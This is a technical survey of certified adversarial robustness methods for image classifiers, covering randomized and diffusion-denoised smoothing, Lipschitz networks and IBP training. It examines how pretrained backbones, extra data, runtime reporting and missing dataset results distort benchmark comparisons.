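In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 57% to 71.1% without training a new network. Their paper, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, applied randomized smoothing to two public models, an image generator and a classifier. Matching training budgets and tuning effort doesn't help much in judging such a result, because nearly all the training happened before the defence existed. A reader needs to know how much of the 14-point gain comes from the defence and how much from the models it uses.

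### Diffusion-denoised smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing needs a classifier that stays accurate under heavy noise, which ordinary pretrained classifiers don't. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, and placed it in front of an unchanged pretrained classifier. Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, so they learn to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one at many noise levels.

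To certify one image, the program does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. It looks up the matching noise level of the diffusion model. At each level, the model expects an image multiplied by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, so the two kinds of noise match when σ² = (1 − α)/α. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale counts as 1.0 here and gives α = 0.5.
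3. It multiplies the noisy image by √α (about 0.71 in this example) and runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. It classifies this estimate with the pretrained classifier.
5. It repeats the first four steps with fresh noise, counts the votes and calculates the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certificate is valid however badly the denoiser works, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together count as a single classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the vote shares and therefore the radii.

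Diffusion models usually denoise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used one step because the usual procedure adds new noise at each step and tends to invent details that change what the picture shows. A procedure without the added noise raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

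### What was behind the 71%

Carlini and colleagues don't list the architectures of the competing methods. Cohen and colleagues, whose method is the usual baseline, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Many later smoothing papers also used these two standard convolutional networks.

| Network | Parameters | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | |
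| Diffusion model | 552 million | ImageNet |
| BEiT large, the classifier | 305 million | ImageNet and a larger collection |
| ResNet-50, the usual baseline | about 26 million | ImageNet |
| **CIFAR-10** | | |
| Diffusion model | 50 million | CIFAR-10 |
| ViT-B/16, the main classifier | 87 million | ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images), then CIFAR-10 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, the alternative classifier | 36 million | CIFAR-10 |
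| ResNet-110, the usual baseline | about 2 million | CIFAR-10 |

The ImageNet system has 857 million parameters, more than 30 times as many as a ResNet-50. Without any defence, its BEiT classifier labels 88.6% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, the figures are 82.8% and 67%. Most of the gap of about 16 points between the smoothed classifiers was therefore already present without smoothing, when the gap was about 13 points.

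Carlini and colleagues include a column in their tables that shows whether each method used extra data. On ImageNet, only their own method is marked as using it. The column doesn't show how much extra data a method used, and there is no similar column for model size.

Papers that reuse the numbers also tend to drop the marks. On CIFAR-10, the table has two rows for SmoothAdv, a method that trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples. At radius 0.5, it certifies 57.6% without extra data and 63.4% with it. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) includes both rows but no data column, so SmoothAdv appears twice with different results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists only the 63.4%, without a mark.

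The lead on ImageNet also disappears at larger radii. At 2.0, diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies 29.5%, against 30.4% for an ensemble method called DRT, and at 3.0 it certifies 13.1% against 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds false content when the noise is very strong. Their use of 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, where Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, may also play a part. With σ = 1.0 and α = 0.001, an image can reach radius 3.0 only if at most three of the 10,000 copies are classified differently from the rest. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 100, which is about three times the proportion.

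### How much the pretrained classifier contributes

Carlini and colleagues tested two classifiers on CIFAR-10, using the same diffusion model to denoise the inputs to both. They also briefly fine-tuned each classifier on CIFAR-10 images that had been noised and then denoised.

| Classifier | Extra data | Radius 0.5, unchanged | Radius 0.5, fine-tuned | Radius 1.0, unchanged | Radius 1.0, fine-tuned |
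|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 55.7% | 63.8% | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| ViT | yes | 63.0% | 65.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the ViT leads by 7.3 points at radius 0.5. After fine-tuning, it leads by 1.7 points at that radius and is slightly behind at radius 1.0. Most of its initial advantage seems to have come from better tolerance of the flaws that denoising leaves in an image, and the smaller network can learn that tolerance from CIFAR-10 alone. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra data, because the ViT also has a different architecture and more than twice as many parameters.

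The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet allows a comparison without outside images. It beats the best earlier method without extra data by 3.4 points at radius 0.5 (63.8% against 60.4%) but trails the best by 3.4 points at radius 1.0 (36.4% against 39.8%). The new approach therefore improves on earlier smoothing at small radii without extra data, although its denoiser and classifier together have 86 million parameters, far more than a ResNet-110. There is no such experiment for ImageNet, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the 14-point difference comes from the method and how much from its components.

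### A comparison with shared components

Hedayatnia and colleagues aim to improve the fine-tuning. The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the denoised image differs from the original and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on (a "covariate shift"). They adjust random noise in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, to find noise that leads to especially misleading images after denoising. They then train the classifier on those images.

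To test this, they ran three versions with the same components: an unchanged classifier, one fine-tuned with random noise as Carlini and colleagues had done, and one trained with the new method. On CIFAR-10, all three used a ResNet-110 behind the 50-million-parameter diffusion model. On ImageNet, they used the 552-million-parameter diffusion model and the 87-million-parameter classifier BEiT-v2 base.

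Their CIFAR-10 certified accuracies at radius 0.5 can be compared with those of Carlini and colleagues, who used the same diffusion model.

| Classifier | Unchanged | Fine-tuned with random noise | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | 55.7% | 63.8% | – |
| ViT | 63.0% | 65.5% | – |

The first row shows a gain of 5.8 points from the new training method. If Hedayatnia and colleagues had quoted the best published result instead of re-running the baseline, their method would have appeared to lose by 2.7 points. The choice of classifier makes a difference of up to 18 points in the first column, three times the effect under study. (Certification differs a little between the rows, since Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 test images and 10,000 noisy copies, while Carlini and colleagues used the full test set and 100,000.)

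Each table entry is the best result over several noise levels, but the gain remains when both methods use σ = 0.5. At that noise level, the new method raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.8% to 62.8% and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 75.2%.

On ImageNet, the three versions reach certified accuracies of 62%, 68% and 74% at radius 0.5. The best version gains 6 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain would have been about 3 points over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues published, because they used a larger classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues evaluated only 100 ImageNet images, so each image counts for a full percentage point.

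Only the diffusion-denoised rows share components. The CIFAR-10 table also lists six older results that match published numbers, including those for SmoothAdv and MACER. Hedayatnia and colleagues say they used a ResNet-110 for all smoothing methods, and the older ones may well have the same classifier architecture, but most have no denoiser and none has this diffusion model.

The table doesn't mark SmoothAdv as using extra data, which makes the new method look worse. At radius 0.5, SmoothAdv's 63.4% is just above the new method's 62.8%. If the table used SmoothAdv's result without extra data, 57.6%, the strongest older method would be MACER at 59.0%, and the new method would lead by 3.8 points.

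The paper's average certified radii (ACR) aren't comparable across all rows either. On MNIST at σ = 0.5, 10,000 copies allow a radius of at most 1.60, and the fine-tuned baseline classifies 95.0% of the images correctly. If misclassified images count as zero, its ACR can't exceed 1.52, but the table lists 1.547. Hedayatnia and colleagues apparently averaged over correctly classified images only, while the older rows follow the usual definition. ACR can therefore be compared safely only among the rows they ran themselves.

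### A pretrained encoder beside leaderboard numbers

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) build a classifier on FARE-4, a pretrained encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content. FARE-4's developers made it by fine-tuning CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs, to resist adversarial perturbations. Emmanouilidis and colleagues leave FARE-4 unchanged and train a few small layers on top so that the images of each class form roughly a Gaussian cloud. They describe each cloud by an ellipsoid and assign a new image to the class whose ellipsoid fits best. The margin over the second-best class gives a safe distance in the encoder's output. To get a radius for the image itself, they divide this distance by an estimate of the encoder's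 local Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the encoder amplifies small changes near the image.

They compare their results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with figures from the SoK leaderboard:

| Dataset and radius | Ellipsoid classifier | Best quoted result without a diffusion model | Diffusion-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
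| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45.7% | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 31.1% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figures in the last column come from Carlini and colleagues' results for the fine-tuned ViT. Emmanouilidis and colleagues include diffusion-denoised smoothing in their ImageNet table but not in their CIFAR-10 table. Including it there would reduce their lead at radius 0.5 from 18.0 points to 12.7.

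Neither lead measures the benefit of the ellipsoid classifier, because no other method in the comparison uses FARE-4. The new system differs from its competitors in the encoder, the training data, the training loss, the classifier and the certificate. It would help to test randomized smoothing with FARE-4, and an ordinary linear classifier on FARE-4 with the same Lipschitz estimate. On ImageNet, the new system beats the best quoted method without a diffusion model by only 0.7 points at each radius. Since its encoder was trained on far more data than a ResNet-50, its certification method might even be weaker than smoothing if both used the same encoder and training data.

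Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the local Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest one. This estimate can fall below the true constant, so their percentages are not certified accuracies in the usual sense. The assumption of Gaussian clouds is less of a concern, because a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant would make the radius valid for each test image whatever the shape of the clouds.

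### Generated training data

Extra data can also come from a generator that has seen nothing outside the benchmark. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained diffusion models on the training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, produced labelled images with them and mixed these into the training of a Lipschitz network. They then used a strong classifier to discard the 20% of generated images that seemed to match their labels least. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 36/255 for the same network:

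| Real to generated images | Filtered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| real only | – | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | no | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| 1 : 1 | yes | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 3 | yes | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| generated only | yes | 75.4% | 47.6% |

In the main comparison, the network reaches 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on CIFAR-100. The published results for SLL, the strongest competitor trained only on real images, are 65.8% and 36.5%. Generated data adds 8.9 points to the network's result on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Without it, the network's lead over SLL shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.6 to 2.5 on CIFAR-100.

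The network's direct predecessor, LiResNet, also trained on generated images and certified 70.0% on CIFAR-10, more than the new network achieves on real images alone. A fair test of the new architecture therefore requires training both networks on the same generated data, which Hu, Leino and colleagues also did. When both networks use the older data procedure, the new layers raise certified accuracy from 70.0% to 75.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.5% to 46.5% on CIFAR-100. The improved data procedure adds another 2.5 and 3.6 points, respectively. On ImageNet, the team introduced the new layers and two million generated images together, so the increase from 35.0% to 38.3% could come from either.

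A fixed correction for generated data would be unreliable because the benefit of the data probably depends on the method. Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Lipschitz networks are hard to fit even to their training set, and with easier images they use less of their limited capacity on outliers. A network that fits its training data easily might gain much less.

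The filter also brings in outside data because its classifier was trained on 940 million images, although the diffusion models were trained only on the benchmark. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the filter has a small effect of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. A comparison that allows no outside data could use the unfiltered results.

### Controls that separate a defence from its backbone

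Comparing a defended model with an undefended model that has the same backbone shows how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 published models with adversarial training, which is not a certified defence but raises the same question. On ImageNet, their clean accuracy is on average 17.9 points below that of the best standard model and 8.5 points below that of a standard model with the same architecture. More than half of the 17.9-point gap is therefore due to the choice of architecture.

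The architectures have to match exactly, though. When Bunzel found no published accuracy for an architecture, he used the accuracy of a related one. On CIFAR-100, the average gap is 17.5 points with these substitutes included and 14.0 with exact matches only.

At σ = 0.25, diffusion-denoised smoothing lowers BEiT's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 88.6% to 82.8%. On CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning, clean accuracy falls from 97.9% to 91.2% for the ViT and from 95.2% to 85.9% for the Wide-ResNet, so the more accurate classifier loses less.

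Testing the **old method on the new backbone** is the most informative control for a claim that a new method is better, because it gives the older method the same components. Hu, Leino and colleagues built several older Lipschitz layers into the final part of their own network, kept everything else the same, including the data, and compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at radius 36/255.

| Layer | Published result | In the shared network |
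|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 29.2% | 49.1% |
| Sandwich | 35.3% | 48.3% |
| SLL | 36.5% | 48.9% |
| CHORD, the new layer | – | 50.1% |

SLL is 7.3 points ahead of Cayley in the published results, but Cayley is 0.2 points ahead when both are tested in the same network. The new layer leads by only 1.0 point in that test. The test changes only the dense layers at the end of the network and keeps the convolutions the same, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare in a whole network. Even so, it shows that most of the gap between the published results and 50.1% comes from the rest of the system.

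Researchers who lack the compute to run old methods on a large backbone can instead run the new method on an older, smaller one, as Hedayatnia and colleagues do with ResNet-110. If a gain appears only with the large backbone, the claim should be limited to that backbone.

Where none of these runs is possible, a table can group methods by data and model size to avoid comparing unequal systems directly. The data groups are methods that use only the benchmark's training set, methods that add images from a generator trained on that set, and methods that use any outside data, including whatever a pretrained classifier, encoder or filter has seen. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the fine-tuned ViT (65.5%) leads the best earlier smoothing method without extra data (60.4%) by 5.1 points, but leads SmoothAdv with extra data (63.4%), which is in the same group, by only 2.1. Even this second comparison is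 imperfect, since the two may have used very different amounts of data.

For model size, it makes sense to count every parameter used to classify an image, including those in the denoiser and all members of an ensemble. Generators and filters used only during training belong in a separate column, because they add to the compute needed to build the system but not to run it.

### Comparing the cost per certified image

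A larger backbone requires more computation for each noisy copy, and a smoothing certificate requires thousands of copies. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues process 825 copies per second on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes two weeks for each noise level. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on older hardware.

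Published times for ImageNet are hard to compare:

| System | Minutes per certified image | Noisy copies | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 1.8 | 100,000 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Ordinary smoothing | 3.0 | not stated | Emmanouilidis and colleagues |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 25.6 | not stated | Emmanouilidis and colleagues |
| DensePure | 36.5 | not stated | Emmanouilidis and colleagues |
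| DensePure | 52 | 10,000 | Lei and colleagues |
| Ellipsoid classifier on FARE-4 | 2.7 | none | Emmanouilidis and colleagues |

DensePure is a variant of diffusion-denoised smoothing that denoises in several steps and takes a vote over repeated attempts. The 52-minute figure comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) and was measured on an A800 processor. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32 for their ImageNet system. Certification with 10,000 noisy copies takes more than four hours if that is the time for one copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a batch of 32.

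Emmanouilidis and colleagues conclude that their method is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones (the table gives 9 to 13). That fairly describes the measured times, but it doesn't isolate the time needed for certification. They don't state the processor, the number of noisy copies or the number of gradient samples for CLEVER. Smoothing time is proportional to the number of copies, so if ordinary smoothing took 3.0 minutes with 100,000 copies, it would need about 18 seconds with 10,000 and be nine times faster than the ellipsoid classifier. The comparison is also between the time for a probabilistic proof and the time for an estimate.

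A good runtime column gives the seconds per certified image, along with the processor, the batch size and the number of noisy copies per image. The table should list the time for an ordinary prediction separately, because a smoothed classifier has to take a vote over noisy copies even when it doesn't compute a certified radius.

Comparing computation can also show whether a computationally demanding component is necessary. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to represent noisy and clean versions of an image in the same way, then fine-tuned it to classify noisy images directly. They report that it achieves certified accuracy on ImageNet that is on average 5.3 points higher than Carlini and colleagues' system, and that it needs on average 85 times less computation at inference than diffusion-based methods. This suggests that high certified accuracy doesn't require a separate denoiser,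 at least if one is willing to train a new network.

### The case for judging the whole system

Someone deploying a robust classifier has little reason to care which part of it accounts for its robustness. Carlini and colleagues present the use of off-the-shelf models as the point of their work, since it lets a defence benefit from the vast resources that others put into image classifiers and generators. When a better classifier appears, a user can swap it in.

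Most papers on Lipschitz networks introduce one technique and test it in a standard setup so that the comparison is fair. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that this has kept the field on old architectures and left possible gains unexplored, so they set out to optimise architecture, layers and data together.

There is a good case for letting each defence use the strongest backbone it can, because the ability to use a strong backbone is a property of the defence, and not every defence has it. Smoothing works with any classifier, whereas a Lipschitz method needs a network with a useful bound on its Lipschitz constant, which an off-the-shelf transformer such as BEiT doesn't provide. Requiring every method to use a ResNet-50 would hide one of smoothing's main advantages.

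But the argument only supports claims about whole systems, such as "this combination has the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5". It doesn't show that one defence is better than another that never had access to the same components. Anyone who judges whole systems also has to count everything those systems require, including the time per image. A researcher deciding which technique to develop further needs the controlled comparison, which could show, for example, that a new layer added one point and a data procedure added nine.

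Both kinds of result fit in one table, with the best complete system in one row and the versions with shared components below it. For the 71.1% on ImageNet, the most useful missing row is BEiT without a denoiser, fine-tuned directly on noisy images as Cohen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50. The gain would be due to the classifier if this model also certified about 71%, and mostly to the denoiser if it stayed near 57%.

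## When CIFAR-100 or ImageNet results were never reported

A researcher comparing a new CIFAR-100 result with MTL-IBP will not find MTL-IBP's CIFAR-100 figure in the usual sources. CTBench, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, covers neither CIFAR-100 nor ImageNet, and Li and colleagues' leaderboard has no CIFAR-100 ranking. It therefore helps to start a comparison with a table of methods and datasets that shows which results exist.

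### Which family reports what

The table below covers twelve papers from the three families, including two not mentioned earlier in this report. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) gave SOC networks a more flexible final layer and a certificate called CRC-Lip. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, a Lipschitz network whose layers need less memory than earlier ones. Each entry is a certified accuracy. Where a paper reports results both with and without generated training data, the table uses the result without it.

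| Method | Norm and radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoothing** | | | | | |
| Gaussian smoothing, 2019 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 43% | not reported | not reported | 49% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, 2022 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 65.5% | not reported | not reported | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuning against covariate shift, 2025 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 62.8% | not reported | not reported | 74% |
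| **Lipschitz networks** | | | | | |
| AOL, 2022 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.0% | 33.7% | not reported | not reported |
| SOC with CRC-Lip, 2022 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 66.5% | 38.5%, ten classes checked | not reported | not reported |
| LiResNet, 2023 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.6% | 40.2% | 29.0% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 73.2% | 44.1% | 35.0% | 41.2% |
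| **IBP-based training** | | | | | |
| CROWN-IBP with faster bounds, 2020 | ℓ∞, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, otherwise 1/255 | 33.4% | not reported | 15.9% | 8.7%, images shrunk to 64 × 64 |
| CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, best of the three, 2023 | ℓ∞, 2/255 on CIFAR-10, otherwise 1/255 | 63.8% | not reported | 26.4% | 13.3%, images shrunk to 64 × 64 |
| CTBench, best method, 2025 | the same | 64.4% | not reported | 27.7% | not reported |
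| Pareto fronts by Kaulen and colleagues, best method, 2026 | the same | 64.6% | not reported | 30.7% | not reported |

All three smoothing papers use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the datasets Cohen and colleagues chose in 2019. Sun and colleagues use the same pair in their study of ACR, as does *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023), which tightens the smoothing certificate. All five Lipschitz papers include CIFAR-100, and the three newest cover all four datasets.

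None of the four IBP entries includes CIFAR-100. Two of them go beyond Tiny ImageNet and also have results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64. The leaderboard lists such a result for the original 2018 IBP paper, with a certified accuracy of 6.13%. Twelve entries are too few to establish that no IBP paper has ever used CIFAR-100, but a search for one that has is likely to fail.

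In this table, the CIFAR-100 column only allows comparisons among Lipschitz networks. The ImageNet column has entries from all three families, but they cover three different threat models and two image sizes, which limits how many can be compared.

### Why the cells are empty

Habit probably explains many of the gaps. Researchers need published results to compare against, so they choose the datasets that competing papers used. The first influential paper in a family can therefore determine the datasets for years. Lai and colleagues say they similarly chose their radii by the convention of earlier work.

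The most obvious possible explanation is the amount of computation required, which differs greatly between the families. A smoothing certificate with 100,000 noisy copies needs 100,000 runs of the network per image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs a single forward pass, according to Brau and colleagues. For a complete verifier, the time limit gives an upper bound on the computation.

| Images to certify | Smoothing, 100,000 copies | Lipschitz network | Complete verifier, 1,000-second limit |
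|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet | 1 billion runs | 10,000 runs | at most 116 days |
| 500 from ImageNet | 50 million runs | 500 runs | at most 6 days |
| All 50,000 ImageNet validation images | 5 billion runs | 50,000 runs | at most 579 days |

In practice, verifiers finish far sooner because they settle most images well within the time limit. Each run also takes longer on ImageNet because the images are larger. Hu and colleagues certified LiResNet on all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute, and they observe that most smoothing papers certify at most 1,000 images.

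Certification time can explain why smoothing papers use a small part of ImageNet, but not why they prefer CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image, and at that rate either CIFAR test set takes about 42 hours for one noise level. A group with enough compute for only two datasets has to leave something out, but the choice of CIFAR-10 over CIFAR-100 looks like habit.

For Lipschitz networks, the obstacle was memory during training. According to the LiResNet paper, nothing in theory prevented older designs such as Cayley and SOC from training on ImageNet, but their orthogonal layers did not easily fit into memory with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Lai and colleagues had the same problem on Tiny ImageNet. Their LOT network with an initial width of 32 channels certified 27.9%, but versions with 48 and 64 channels ran out of memory. They marked the missing results in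 their table with a dash and explained the dash in the caption, which most papers don't do.

Loose bounds can make a result useless even when there is enough memory to compute it. Mao and colleagues cite work showing that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with network depth. A loose bound L on the Lipschitz constant has the same effect. For one training method, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists a bound of 13.58 for a small CIFAR-10 network and about 65,464 for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. If the top score leads by 10, the formula margin / (√2·L) gives a radius of 0.52 with the first bound and 0.0001 with the second, which is a small fraction of one brightness step. For a competing method, the ImageNet entry is just "infeasible".

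More classes make certification harder too, because the top class has to outscore every other class. LiResNet's developers trained on between 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10%, and the robust network's clean and certified accuracy by 30%. The number of classes can also affect training time, as it did for CROWN-IBP until Xu and colleagues stopped bounding each class separately.

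Training difficulty can't be why IBP papers leave out CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes and four times as many pixels per image, so anyone who can train an IBP network on it can train one on CIFAR-100.

The remaining possibility is that authors tried a dataset, found that their method did badly and left the result out. Nothing in the twelve papers suggests this, but unpublished runs usually leave no evidence.

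A reader can sometimes rule out heavy computation or difficulty as the reason for a missing result, as in the two CIFAR-100 cases above, but still can't tell whether the cause was habit or unfavourable results. Even an explained gap can be ambiguous, because a network that runs out of memory on one graphics processor may fit on a larger one. A missing result therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a method performs badly on that dataset, let alone that it would do well.

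### How deterministic ℓ2 certificates reached ImageNet

Researchers can report some missing results once they remove a technical obstacle. When Hu, Leino and colleagues published their ImageNet result, they knew of only one earlier Lipschitz paper with one, the 2023 paper that introduced LiResNet. LiResNet's developers changed the network and the training loss.

The network change was to the residual blocks, which deep networks need to train well. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so y = x + g(x). The usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g, which is loose if g partly cancels x. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x, the block halves every input, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. The bounds of successive blocks multiply, so the bound for twelve such blocks is 1.5¹², or about 130. In LiResNet, g is a single convolution, and the nonlinear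 function comes after the block instead of inside it. The sum x + g(x) is therefore also a convolution, and the program can estimate its constant directly.

The new loss handles the large number of classes by requiring a margin over all competing classes at once. Earlier training pushed away only the strongest competing class. On Tiny ImageNet, that class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images during the first 100 epochs, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10, so training could push one class away while another moved closer.

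Later papers raised the ImageNet result step by step:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with CHORD layers, 2024 | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
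| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Lai and colleagues broke down their gain over a LiResNet that certified 35.3% in their table. A new loss added 1.3 points, a different pooling layer added 0.5, and the new orthogonal layers that gave the network its name added another 0.5.

Hu and colleagues instead made the network much larger in LipNeXt. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at every step, which takes a few extra matrix multiplications, and the network shifts parts of the image sideways where others use convolutions. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but one epoch takes only 1.7 times as long (17.8 minutes against 10.5 on eight H100 processors). LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. It leads the BRONet trained with generated images by only 0.5 points, and nobody has reported an ImageNet result for LipNeXt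 trained with such images.

Deterministic certificates are still far behind smoothing at larger radii. At a radius of 1.0, the best LipNeXt model reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for LiResNet, while diffusion-denoised smoothing reaches 54.3% with a pretrained classifier.

### A CIFAR-100 result that checks ten classes

A table cell can also look filled when its number measures something different from the numbers around it, as with the 38.5% for SOC with CRC-Lip on CIFAR-100.

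Singla and Feizi replaced the usual final layer of weighted sums with a more expressive small network that has one hidden layer, and kept the earlier layers 1-Lipschitz. A perturbation of size r in the image can therefore move the small network's input by at most r, so a radius certified for the small network also holds for the image. To find that radius, they solve an optimisation problem for each rival class, which gives a distance within which the prediction cannot switch to that class. The smallest of these distances is the certified radius.

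With 100 classes, this means solving 99 optimisation problems per image, which required too much computation. Singla and Feizi therefore considered only the ten classes with the highest scores. These include the predicted class, so the program checked nine other classes and ignored the remaining 90.

Their own theorem takes the minimum over all rival classes, and Hu and colleagues define the radius of a multi-class classifier the same way. Leaving out rivals can never make the minimum smaller, so any error makes the radius too large. The certificate would still cover all 100 classes if the ignored ones were provably too far away to matter, but the paper's main text contains no such argument.

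For ordinary Lipschitz networks, it is enough to calculate the margin over the highest-scoring rival class, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, does. The same constant limits how fast the margin over any class can shrink, so the class with the smallest margin also has the smallest guaranteed distance. In Singla and Feizi's small network, however, the margins over different classes can shrink at different rates.

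Suppose the network gives "dog" a score of 10, the runner-up "fox" 9, and "wolf", in eleventh place, 7. If the margin over "fox" shrinks by 2 per unit of distance, that boundary is 1/2 = 0.5 away. If the margin over "wolf" shrinks by 10 per unit, that boundary is 3/10 = 0.3 away. The top-ten check leaves out "wolf" and gives a radius of 0.5, so the image counts as certified at 108/255 (about 0.42) even though "wolf" can win at 0.3. At 36/255 (about 0.14), the result happens to be correct because the distance is below 0.3.

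A quick additional test could settle most images. Because the hidden units use a smooth version of ReLU whose slope never exceeds 1, the margin over any class can't shrink faster than the largest stretching factor of the hidden layer's weights multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights. If this product is at most 10 for every rival, a margin of 1.41 over the eleventh class is enough to rule out all 90 ignored classes at 36/255. Only the images that fail this test need more optimisation. Even without the test, the full check needs to cover only the roughly 3,850 images already certified, because adding rivals can only remove certificates. It would require solving about 350,000 more optimisation problems.

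The error is probably small, since the ten highest-scoring classes should include nearly all those that could overtake the correct one. On CIFAR-10, where the program checks all ten classes, the new final stage and pooling layer raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by an average of 6.0 points over six network depths. On CIFAR-100, the average gain was 6.5 points. If the shortcut had greatly inflated the CIFAR-100 results, we would expect a larger difference between the two gains, although gains on different datasets needn't be equal.

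Singla and Feizi disclose the shortcut in their description of the experiments, but Lai and colleagues list the 38.5% unmarked beside certificates that cover all 100 classes. Lai and colleagues' conclusion still holds because BRONet's 40.2% is higher. However, someone with a new method at 38.0% would wrongly conclude that it had scored below a complete certificate.

### Why averages over reported datasets mislead

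Giving each method a single score by averaging whatever results exist can penalize a method for having results on a harder dataset. Suppose method A certifies 60% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100, while method B certifies 58% on CIFAR-10 and has no other reported results. A averages 47.5% and B averages 58%, so B scores 10.5 points higher even though A does better on the only dataset they share. Without its CIFAR-100 result, A would have averaged 60% and ranked above B.

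Published results produce the same effect. AOL's two certified accuracies at 36/255 are 64.0% and 33.7%, which average 48.9%. LipNeXt's four accuracies average 48.4%, so it ranks below AOL, even though it is 9.2 points better on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 points better on CIFAR-100.

Filling the gap with a number doesn't help. Entering zero for method B gives it an average of 29%, which penalizes it for an experiment that may never have been run. Entering A's 35% gives B 46.5%, but then the outcome depends entirely on the assumption that the two methods perform equally on CIFAR-100. B would need 37% on CIFAR-100 to match A's average, and nobody knows whether it would reach that.

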